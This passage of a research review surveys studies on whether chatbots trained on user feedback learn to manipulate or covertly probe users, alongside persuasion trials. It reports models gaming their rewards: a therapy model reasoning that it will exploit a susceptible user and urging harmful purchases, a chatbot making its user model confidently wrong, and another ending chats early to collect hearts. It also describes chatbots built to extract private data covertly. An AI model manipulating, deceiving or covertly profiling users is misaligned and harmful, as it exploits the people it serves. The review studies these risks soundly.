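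The researchers also prompted a therapy model, trained on users of whom 10% were susceptible, to write out its reasoning before replying. One user wanted a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. The model wrote that she was highly influenced by its opinions and that it planned to use this to its advantage, then told her to buy the bag. When an "external observer" pointed out that it had advised similar people differently, it wrote that it had tailored its replies to her traits and defended the practice.

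Such frank plans were rare, and the model far more often argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one deliberately extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill this person. When asked whether he should take it, the model advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. Williams and Carroll call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency to find justifications for what one already wants to do. They had never trained the model on written reasoning, so the distortion came from training on its replies alone.

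The traces are good evidence that the traits in the notes affected the advice, because the same user got sound advice when the traits changed. They are weaker evidence about the model's motive. Milder instructions had produced only vague reasons, so the researchers used what they call a very extreme prompt, which instructed the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it reached the root. A model given such instructions may well invent a motive. Because the notes already described the user, the traces also couldn't show the model planning to discover the user's traits.

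### A reward for finding out

Many personalized systems depend on a long history with each user, which new users don't have. Wan and colleagues tried to train a chatbot to learn what it needed about the user during the conversation. Their method, CURIO, uses four language models. One is the chatbot in training, and another plays the user. The third scores the finished conversation, as in ordinary training. The fourth, the user model, reads the conversation after each exchange and estimates the probability that the user belongs to each of several types.

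Write $b_t(u)$ for the probability that the user model gives to type $u$ after $t$ exchanges, and $u^*$ for the user's true type, which the researchers know because they created the user. One version of the bonus, leaving out any discount for delay, is

$$r_t = \log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$$

The chatbot's bonus is positive when an exchange raises the probability that the user model assigns to the correct answer, and negative when it lowers that probability. Say a student is equally likely to prefer stories or hands-on exercises, and their next message moves the estimate to 90% for stories. If they do prefer stories, the bonus is 0.85 bits. If they don't, it is −2.32 bits. When the user model's estimates are accurate, the student prefers stories in 90% of such cases, and the average bonus is 0.53 bits. This equals the information gained from the reply, so a chatbot that maximizes the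 bonus chooses messages by expected information gain, the measure that Choudhury and colleagues used to choose questions.

Another version rewards any fall in the user model's uncertainty, without using the true type. In the example it gives 0.53 bits whether the estimate is right or wrong. The two versions give the same reward on average as long as the user model is well calibrated. The rewards can differ if the chatbot can make the user model confidently wrong, and in training it learned to do so. Some teacher models insisted on hands-on exercises even after the student had asked for stories. They did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the chatbot was trying to convince the user model that everyone was of one type. This is similar to the recommender that changes its readers to make their clicks easier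 to predict. A developer who rewards a chatbot for becoming more certain about its users could get one that pushes them into a category.

The versions that checked against the true type avoided this, and only they taught the model to ask about learning style in its first turn. Google's Gemini, acting as judge, also rated the log version's conversations better than those of the ordinary model and all the other versions.

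The main reward in these lessons ignored the student's style, so Wan and colleagues' other task is a better test of whether ordinary training overlooks useful questions. In that task, a chatbot acting as a health adviser talked with a simulated user for several turns and then recommended one of several exercise strategies. It earned the main reward only if it recommended the strategy that suited the user's profile, so learning about the user was clearly useful.

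| Health adviser | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54% |
| Rewarded for the correct recommendation | 68.5% |
| Same, with the curiosity bonus | 87.5% |

Ordinary training improved the adviser by 14.5 percentage points without any reward for information. Better questions may account for some of that gain, but Wan and colleagues suspect that the model memorised which superficial details went with which strategy, because it did noticeably worse on users who weren't in its training data. The model trained with a reward for information asked questions that distinguished one type of user from another, and this carried over better to new users.

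### Why approval alone might stop short of probing

Together, the two experiments suggest that models learn to use the most easily available information first. The therapy models used whatever cue the opening contained, even a favourite colour, and the ordinary health adviser probably relied on surface details too. The better a model can already guess the user's type, the less it gains from asking a question. Asking became a reliable habit when Wan and colleagues rewarded gaining information directly.

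That habit still wasn't a covert experiment on persuadability, because a student can easily see why a teacher asks whether they prefer stories, and the teacher uses the answer to teach. The therapy models exploited an estimate of the user to win approval without telling the user, but nobody has shown that they asked anything in order to form that estimate.

Carroll thinks the missing step is small. In his reply to the critic, he agreed that more experiments were needed on whether models can judge from several turns of conversation how manipulable someone is. But he expected the same harmful behaviour, and described a possible two-turn version in which the model first asks a question that helps it decide between strategies and then chooses whether to manipulate.

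Carroll's explanation of a different result gives a reason to doubt that the step is so small. The critic had pointed to an Anthropic study in which models tampered with their own reward in only 7 of about 36,000 trials, even after training designed to lead them to do so. Carroll said this was why he had been surprised by how easily his models learned to manipulate. He guessed that exploration had been easier in his experiments because the model got a denser signal of improvement. A slightly more encouraging reply gets a slightly better rating, so training can strengthen the behavior gradually. Probing gets less of this gradual signal, because a question improves the rating only if the model also acts on the answer.

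The model needn't learn to probe users and tailor its replies at the same time. If it already varies its later replies according to what users say, as it did with identical openings, then any first message that happens to draw a clearer answer will tend to end up in better-rated conversations. Training could then gradually favor such messages. Williams and Carroll's results suggest that tailoring comes first, which would make probing easier to learn. A fairly inexpensive experiment, using the therapy setting with identical openings, more turns and a stable training method, would do much to show whether this happens.

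Two later experiments don't settle whether chatbots learn to probe their users. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether their chatbot used the answers to its questions. Meta's chatbot, which learned from real users' heart emojis, picked up a much cruder habit of overusing "bye". Han and colleagues link this to users' tendency to give hearts when closing a conversation. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said "bye" repeatedly. Ending conversations early is nearly the opposite of probing, because it removes the later turns in which the chatbot could use an answer.

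Who gives the feedback also affects whether a model can learn to target individuals. Paid annotators usually rate conversations they took no part in, and the model has no information about them. Williams and Carroll point out that the model can then learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It can target individuals when the person in the conversation also gives the rating, as when users click a thumbs-up button or annotators rate their own chats with the model.

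### How far simulated users can stand in for people

No real person took part in either experiment, which is an obvious objection to both. Williams and Carroll reply that repeatedly deploying such models to collect feedback would be very expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. They also argue that the result doesn't depend on most people resembling the simulated users, because a small minority who reward harmful replies would be enough. They find such a minority plausible because people like validation, often judge an answer before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few might also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

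This is a good answer for the one-turn therapy result, because the simulation had to supply only an opening message and a rating, and surely some real users would thank a chatbot for telling them to buy the handbag. It is less clear that real messages would identify those users as plainly as the simulated ones do, though the variants with fainter clues help address that doubt.

The argument is much weaker for probing, which depends on how people answer. Williams and Carroll also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which real annotators gave the feedback and models learned to mislead them about whether answers were correct. The study supports the general worry about training on approval, but it concerned how people judged answers, not what their replies revealed about them. A later LessWrong post also questions whether its evidence is valid.

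*PRISM-X* (2026) compared human conversations with simulated ones and found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and became more so, while real users' sycophancy rose only gently. In the human conversations, flattery from one side encouraged flattery from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so in its next turn.

This could bias a training experiment either way. If nearly every simulated user agrees warmly with whatever the chatbot says, agreement reveals little about any of them, and a probe looks less useful than it would with people. But a simulated user whose instructions specify a type may state it as soon as the chatbot asks. Real people are vaguer about themselves and less consistent, so a model could learn in simulation to ask questions that would reveal little in a real chat. In adaptive testing terms,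 the first problem lowers the items' discrimination (how well they distinguish between people) and the second raises it.

Better simulators may reduce these problems. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator by rewarding replies that are hard to tell apart from the real person's, as judged by a language model given that person's history. They found this effective. Earlier methods had mostly rewarded the simulator for matching the one reply the person actually gave.

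A simulator that sounds like someone isn't guaranteed to give way to the same pressure, however. *UserLM-R1* (2026) argues that the usual tests of simulated users are insufficient because they often assume a cooperative chatbot. It adds 220 test cases in which the chatbot uses one of 11 hostile strategies, such as false urgency or an appeal to sunk costs, to make the simulated user abandon their goal or accept a worse deal. A simulator for studying probing would need to pass a stricter test of whether it gives way to the appeals that persuade the particular person it imitates and resists the ones that don't. Building that test would require records of how real people responded to several appeals, like those Kaptein and van Halteren's email system collected.

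## Tests of whether language models can probe people

Williams and Carroll's therapy models didn't probe their users, perhaps because probing earned too little reward or because the models couldn't do it. Capability tests only help assess the second explanation. In these tests, researchers usually tell a model to find something out and measure how well it does, so a good score doesn't mean the model would try this without instructions. A bad score also matters, because training can't easily strengthen a skill that a model rarely shows.

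To probe a user well, a chatbot would have to choose questions with informative answers and keep trying alternatives until it knew what worked. It would also have to do this with real people, who can be vague, lie or grow suspicious. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Choosing informative questions

To calculate a question's expected information gain, one needs the probability of each answer from each kind of person. Adaptive tests get these probabilities from the answers of thousands of earlier test-takers. Choudhury and colleagues get them from the language model itself. Before each question, their program, BED-LLM, goes through four steps:

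1. It asks the model for a varied list of hypotheses, such as animals the other player might be thinking of.
2. It discards any hypothesis that the model considers incompatible with an earlier answer, and treats the rest as equally likely.
3. It asks the model for a set of possible multiple-choice questions.
4. For every pairing of a hypothesis with a question, it reads off the probability the model gives to each answer. From these it works out each question's expected information gain, and it asks the question with the highest.

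For the woman choosing a phone plan, the hypotheses would be about what kind of customer she is, and the model would have to predict how each kind would respond to a remark about what other people choose.

The researchers tried the method on Twenty Questions, using six models and 100 targets in each of three categories: animals, celebrities and things. Another copy of the model answered the questions. The table gives the average success rate over all models and categories.

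| Method | Correct after 20 questions |
|---|---|
| The model asks whatever question it likes | 30% |
| The model reasons briefly before each question | 40% |
| The program prepares the hypotheses and questions, and the model picks a question | 39% |
| The program calculates the gain but doesn't check hypotheses against earlier answers | 27% |
| The full method | 71% |

With the full method, GPT-4o's success rate on animals rose from 45% to 93%. The model already knew enough about animals to play the game well, but it used that knowledge badly when it chose the questions itself. The models also regularly proposed hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out and became too confident too early. Both problems got worse as the history grew longer.

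A chatbot that experimented on its users implicitly would have no such program, so the first two rows better indicate what these models could do unaided. But all six date from 2024, and newer models that reason at length before replying may do more of the calculation themselves. A company that wanted its chatbot to probe users could also build such a program.

The researchers' other task is closer to measuring persuadability, because taste in films is also less clear-cut than the identity of an animal. A model asked a simulated user, whose profile was a paragraph of text, five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste in films. It then recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated. The full method raised the ratings, but by less than it had improved results in the guessing game, partly because direct prompting already worked fairly well. The gain was clearest when the questioner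 and the simulated user were models from different families. This is encouraging for using the method on people, whose answers will also differ from what the questioner expects.

A more direct comparison is *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which turned an adaptive psychological test into a conversation. A conventional algorithm picks each item from a question bank, and a language model rewords it as a chat message and converts the reply into a score. If the reply is unclear, the model asks a similar question. In simulations, *TestAgent* was as accurate as ordinary adaptive tests with 20% fewer questions on average. On a mental-health questionnaire, it took about 15 questions to match what the other methods achieved with 20. Fifty volunteers who tried both the conversation and a traditional personality test rated the conversation as faster and more natural.

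A 20% reduction would cut the 64 weak chat replies in the earlier calculation to about 51, which is still a lot for one conversation. Asking more questions helped little on the personality test. After five questions, the best version predicted 60% of a test-taker's other answers correctly, and after 50 it predicted 61%. Five questions picked at random gave 57%. These test-takers were mostly GPT-4 playing different personalities, so real people might be harder or easier to measure.

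The volunteers knew they were taking a test, and the developers supplied the question bank. But the study suggests that a test item can still work when turned into ordinary conversation, which a covert test would require.

### Trying alternatives

A chatbot that learns which appeals work on a user by trying them has a bandit problem, and like the greedy rule, it can get stuck on a poor appeal. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models avoid this mistake. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to choose among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The models usually had 100 presses and saw the results so far before each one. In some versions, the models chose among advertisements to show to users instead of buttons.

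The researchers' main measure was suffix failure, in which the model never chooses the best button again after some point. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of runs of 500 presses. In runs of 100 presses, a greedy rule never chose the best button in the second half about 48% of the time, compared with 1% for Thompson sampling. In a few set-ups, the model had the opposite problem and pressed all the buttons about equally often to the end.

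The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a ready-made tally of each button's results and an instruction to reason step by step. It had suffix failures in 3% of longer runs, which rose to 12% without the tally.

These results are dated, since the models are from 2023. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) investigated whether the models had struggled with exploring or with exploiting what they had learned. They first gave models a finished record of results and asked for the button with the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose the wrong button, especially when the record was long or the averages were close, so part of their earlier difficulty was in interpreting the results. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on this task.

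Newer models still struggled when the best choice depended on the situation, as it would if one appeal suited cautious customers and another suited impulsive ones. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to learn from past results which action suited which situation. It did worse than a simple linear regression, even though the true relationship wasn't linear.

The models were much better at suggesting what to try when there were too many options to test. Harris and Slivkins had them propose a short list, such as films to recommend or titles for a scientific abstract, and then let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose from it. This worked far better than the alternatives without a language model. Kaptein and his co-workers had to write their list of persuasive appeals by hand, but a language model could probably write one itself.

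But a model's knowledge of what the options mean can also distort its search. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that what a model already associates with the options biases both its exploration and its exploitation. For example, a chatbot trained on a lot of text about social proof might keep trying it on a customer who had shown no sign of caring what others do.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to pure probing, because pressing a button gave the player only information. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, and the other three half the time. The player had between 2 and 15 presses to gather evidence and then had to name the 90% button. In each round, up to three buttons were unavailable. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the researchers compared them and a wide range of models with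 the best possible strategy.

That strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. To separate two sources of error, the researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded if it had drawn the best conclusion from its evidence. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did. But every model lost more than people did by pressing uninformative buttons, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one set-up. Letting models reason for longer reduced the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced those from badly chosen presses by only 3.0.

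This suggests that models of the GPT-5 generation were better at interpreting evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect. If the same is true in conversation, they would be better at passive inference than at probing. But choosing buttons may be a poor test of this. Models are trained on many conversations in which one person tries to learn what another thinks, so they may choose revealing questions better than they choose buttons. Training can also improve exploration a lot, as it did for Rentschler and Roberts's small Llama model.

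The bandit tests are also much longer than most chats. A suffix failure greatly reduces the total reward over 500 presses, but only slightly over the four or five chances a chatbot might have to sell something in one conversation. It would matter more in a product that keeps information about its users for months.

### Finding things out from real people

Two studies have tested whether chatbots can get information out of people who don't know that this is the chatbot's purpose. In both, the researchers told participants the purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

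*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. One set was for an ordinary chatbot. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal data, either openly, after first giving useful help, or in a warm and sympathetic manner. Participants chatted about whatever they liked, and a program counted the personal details they gave away.

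All three kinds of data-collecting chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed some. When the researchers instead offered a form before the chat, asking for personal details in exchange for a more personalized experience, 24% of people gave any. The largest of the three models collected the most.

The sympathetic version asked for data about as often as the other two data-collecting versions but got less of it. But people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot, and they lied to it less than to the other two. The researchers checked some participants' statements against the records of the site that had recruited them, and confirmed 40 cases of false details. Of these, 33 came from conversations with the direct and help-first versions and only four from conversations with the sympathetic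 one. For measuring users, fewer but more truthful answers could well be more useful, because a question that people often answer falsely reveals little about them.

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) made the chatbot adaptive. Before each reply, a language model read the conversation so far and estimated how willing the user was to share private information and how precisely they shared it. A fixed rule then used the estimate to choose one of four conversational approaches, and another step made the reply less likely to seem intrusive. On samples of real chats, the model's estimates agreed closely with those of human annotators.

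The 84 participants, mostly students in China, each had nine conversations about study, work or daily life. Some chatbots sought a particular kind of private information, such as financial details, and others sought any kind. The baseline had the same hidden goal and disguise but didn't use the four approaches.

When the chatbot tried to get a particular kind of information, it succeeded in 61.7% of conversations with the approaches and 20.2% with the baseline, an increase of 205%. That figure probably overstates the effect. In the paper's breakdown by version, the baseline succeeds in 32.7% of conversations and the other six versions in 57% on average, an increase of about 75%.

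The breakdown is more relevant to probing because it shows how much adapting to the user helped. The adaptive version succeeded in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 63.3% for the best single approach and 56.8% for switching between approaches at random. There were seven versions and two settings, so if the researchers divided the participants evenly, only about six people used each version in each setting. Gaps of 10 or 17 points between groups that small could be partly due to chance. The adaptive version also obtained only slightly more of the details it sought, 1.02 per conversation compared with 0.96 for two of the fixed approaches.

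Participants didn't seem to notice what the chatbot was doing. Many thought it asked questions to help them better, and some called it polite, patient and warm. Zhang and colleagues report that users rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy. The ratings support this best when the chatbot tried to collect any private information it could, where people rated the adaptive version higher than the baseline for usability, trust and satisfaction. When it tried to collect specific information, the two versions' ratings were about the same. The baseline also collected data covertly, so the study doesn't show how either version would compare with one that didn't.

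These studies show that a chatbot can ask questions for a hidden purpose without most people objecting, and that people will come up with innocent explanations for the questions on their own. Both studies used models well behind today's, the newest being GPT-4o. But the researchers wrote the hidden goal into the chatbots' instructions, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would adopt it on its own.

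The chatbots also tried to get private facts from users rather than measure how persuadable they were. A user who is willing to share their income can state it in one message, but few people could say accurately which sales pitch works on them, so a chatbot would have to infer that from their responses to several attempts. The adaptive chatbot did something a little like this, since getting someone to reveal a secret is a form of influence and the chatbot changed its approach as the user responded. But it didn't choose any message to improve its estimate of the user, and it did nothing more with the information after getting it.

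### Has anyone tested the whole loop?

No published test appears to cover everything from finding out how persuadable someone is to using the answer. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, came closest, with a game that requires the persuader to learn about the other player first. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to reason about what other people know and want.)

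In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target would switch to the persuader's proposal on learning two particular facts, but would prefer a different proposal on learning everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, and which ones to reveal depends on what the target knows and values. The persuader could see this information in half of the games and had to ask or guess in the rest.

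The target in the first experiment was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well at persuading the target when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

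o3 did better than human persuaders at persuading people, both when the targets played an assigned role and when the researchers measured changes in their real opinions. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the information about the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 could persuade people through rhetoric without working out what they thought.

That makes a covert experiment less likely in one respect, because a model that persuades most people with a good general argument has less to gain from asking questions. But o3 came out in April 2025, and later models may succeed with the program where it failed. Real people also reveal a good deal more about what they value without being asked than the program did.

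The game still doesn't test persuadability. A model could learn that a customer cares about price without learning whether she gives way when told what others chose. To test whether it can learn the latter, researchers would need users whose responses to several appeals they already knew, either from earlier measurements or because they had created the users. The users would have to open with similar messages, as in the last variant of Williams and Carroll's therapy setting. The model would then need a chance to ask them questions and, later, to persuade them about something else.

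The natural test is to compare the chatbot with a copy that asks the same questions but receives another user's answers. If the copy persuades people just as well, the real answers didn't help. As with the online shops, researchers would also need to compare the chatbot with one that merely varies its appeals.

With real people, such a test would have to be large. In the earlier invented example, seven weak replies raised an appeal's success rate from 60% to 64%. If the chatbot tried to persuade each person once, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Several attempts per person or better questions would reduce the number. Simulated users would cost far less, but the test would work only if they were realistic enough.

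The same set-up could test both ability and tendency. Researchers could test ability by telling the chatbot to find out what sways each user and to exploit it. If they then told it only to help users choose a phone plan, they could see whether it does the same thing without being asked.

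## Persuasion experiments with people: what knowing the person adds

A chatbot gains from probing its users only if knowing them makes it more persuasive. Researchers can measure this effect without probing by giving a chatbot information about some people, withholding it for others, and comparing how far the two groups' opinions move. If the information barely helps when researchers supply it, asking for it would rarely be worth a turn of the conversation.

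### The largest trials

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to agree with the position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

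The chatbots got personal information in three ways. The simplest was to put the person's rating and written explanation into the prompt. The researchers also trained some models on conversations that came with this information and with details such as age, gender, education, party and ideology. In a third version, a reward model used the same details to choose among candidate replies. Averaged over all three, personalization moved people an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version gained more than 1 point. Most of the other changes the researchers tested made a bigger difference:

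| Change | Extra movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving the chatbot information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
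| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across their prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so knowing the person added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

This gives a rough price for a probe. The average conversation had 5.6 claims over about seven turns, so a turn spent asking instead of informing would cost 0.24 points. The newest GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and for that model the same turn would cost over 1 point, more than twice what the whole profile was worth. (The sum assumes that claims cause persuasion and that each one counts equally. A chatbot can also avoid most of the cost by adding its question to the end of a reply full of facts.)

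The results for the other prompts fit this. Telling the model to draw out the user's views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. So did telling it to frame the argument in terms of the user's moral values. Another prompt described all the strategies and let the model switch among them. It beat the plain instruction by at most 1.37 points, if at all, because that was the second-best prompt's margin over the plain instruction.

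A chatbot may still gain a lot by adapting to its user during the conversation. Even the models without a profile could read and respond to everything the person wrote, so the 0.43 points are only what a profile added. Some of the advantage of conversations over written messages may come from this adaptation, though a conversation also has room for more facts.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

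The reward model in these trials learned from real people what changes minds, so it may look like the kind of experimenter this topic is about. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier persuasive conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. In later chats, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the highest prediction:

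$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in C_t} \hat{V}(h_t, x)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $C_t$ is the set of candidates, and $\hat{V}$ is the predicted persuasive effect.

This is the greedy rule from bandit problems applied to replies, so it doesn't count the information that the person's answer would provide when ranking candidates. If a statement and a question have the same prediction, the rule doesn't favor the question, even if the answer would settle which argument to use next.

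The reward model could still favor a useful question. Participants gave their opinions only before and after the whole conversation, so the model had to learn from final results, not from the reaction to each message. If a certain kind of question tended to come before large shifts in opinion in the earlier chats, the model would give such questions high scores. But the earlier chatbots may have made little use of the answers, in which case the model would have learned to give questions low scores. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the selected replies contained more questions and whether different answers led to different arguments.

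Hackenburg and colleagues found that the reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the reward model probably also selected for something else, perhaps better evidence or arguments that suited what the person had just said. The gain was much smaller with commercial models, averaging 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies were too alike for the choice among them to matter much.

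### Smaller studies with larger effects

Other researchers have found personal information more useful. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, across four studies with 1,788 people. But in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring political messages to people's demographics made them no more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that this didn't settle the matter, noting that they tested only one model with one style of prompt and that their result might be a lower bound. Both teams used one-way written messages, so neither chatbot could learn from people's replies.

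In the best-known study of live conversation, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans held short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned the topics and sides, and each debate had timed stages for opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

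With the personal data, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents without it. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher, and when the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the data, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. The data didn't detectably help human debaters, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

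Measuring what the personal data added, though, requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and changed the value to 0.07. The personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with more than double the odds. The corrected article warns against crediting GPT-4's success to personalization alone. The study no longer supports the claim many people still know it for, that a chatbot with a few facts about you can out-argue one without them.

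*Sensed but Not Told* tested a chatbot with more intimate data. GPT-4 Turbo argued with 24 people about opinions they had chosen themselves. Each person had four spoken conversations through a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the model received a measure of how much these had varied during the person's last turn. In those conversations, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale than in the others. They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of the conversations with this data and 26% of those without. These figures include the two conversations that each person had after learning about the sensing, so they don't estimate the effect of hidden sensing alone. However, the effect on opinions didn't clearly differ before and after people learned about it.

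When the model had the sensor data, an average of 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% when it didn't. Some of the questions were rhetorical, such as one about whether the value of art is limited to human creation, so the difference isn't good evidence that a chatbot has less need to ask when it has another source of information.

When the chatbot received sensor data, it was also instructed to work out the person's state and adapt to it. It had no such instruction in the other conversations. In a pilot test, judges almost always noticed adaptation to emotion in replies written with both the data and the instruction, but only 15% of the time with the instruction alone. So the data changed what the model wrote, but the model may still have misread the person completely. A comparison group where the model got the same instruction but somebody else's heart rate would show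 whether the real signals helped.

### Why the results differ

Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. A difference of 0.57 points out of a possible six equals 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, about 22 times what Hackenburg and colleagues found for personal information. But with only 24 people, a difference had to be at least half a point on the seven-point scale, or about 8 points out of 100, to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.43 points out of 100, a study this small could have reached significance only by luck, and it would then have overstated the benefit almost twentyfold. In the debate study, 150 people faced GPT-4 with personal data and 150 faced it without, and the odds would have had to rise by about 53% to be significant.

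Small samples make such a difference hard to measure but don't show that it is zero. Message length may also be part of the explanation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, and the sensing chatbot could write at most two per reply. A chatbot limited to two sentences has to choose an argument, and knowing the listener could help. Salvi and colleagues saw no difference in GPT-4's writing style with and without the data, and suspect that the data affected which issues it brought up. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation hardly needs to choose, because the listener is quite likely to care about one of them. Like the shop described earlier that can display every product at once, it has little reason to learn its audience's tastes.

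If that is right, knowing the person and giving them more information can partly substitute for each other, and a profile should help most where messages are short, as in notifications, spoken assistants and advertisements. None of these trials varied both message length and personal data, which would test this.

The kind of information also differed. Age and party are weak predictors of whether someone responds better to experts or to other customers, and Kaptein and Eckles had already found that even personality measures explained only a small part of how people differ in this. Heart rate changes from minute to minute, so it could show which argument has just had an effect. Quite possibly, most facts about a person are nearly useless to a persuader and a few are very useful.

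### Do some people move more than others?

The clearest evidence that volume matters came from slowing the chatbot down. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI, instructed to argue with facts, still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, it also raised more money for Save the Children than fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. People who talked to the AI gave 15 pence more of a £1 bonus.

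The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent another eight hours training against it. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across groups of people and versions of the AI, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

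Human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, so the results don't show that reading the other person made up for the persuaders' slowness. The questions may still have helped, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to questions when facts weren't working.

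Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's advantage over human persuaders varied between kinds of people. They split participants into 49 subgroups based on 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and the AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of them. Only two characteristics made a reliable difference to the size of the advantage. It was 8.7 points for people who started out fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 for those who started out fairly favorable, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. It was 7.0 points for people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 for those who knew more.

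These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, so they wouldn't reveal a group that both found easy to persuade. Other trials tested the effect of the AI itself. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. How far they moved didn't depend on how familiar they were with such models, how much news they followed or how interested they were in politics. Of the characteristics tested, only party identification remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with people moving less when the model argued against their own party. Models told to argue for one side persuaded people, but models that simply discussed the issue had no detectable effect.

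Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, although the results varied a lot from study to study. No single factor they tested (the model, the form of the conversation or the subject) explained this variation on its own. Personalization could hardly have explained it either, because only one of the seven studies, the debate study with GPT-4, used it.

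So the characteristics that a survey can measure do little to predict whom a chatbot will persuade. There may still be larger differences between individuals that the surveys missed. Many participants in the expert comparison discussed several issues in separate sessions, so the same data could show whether people whose views shift on one issue tend to shift on others, much as the high-school students of the 1950s did.

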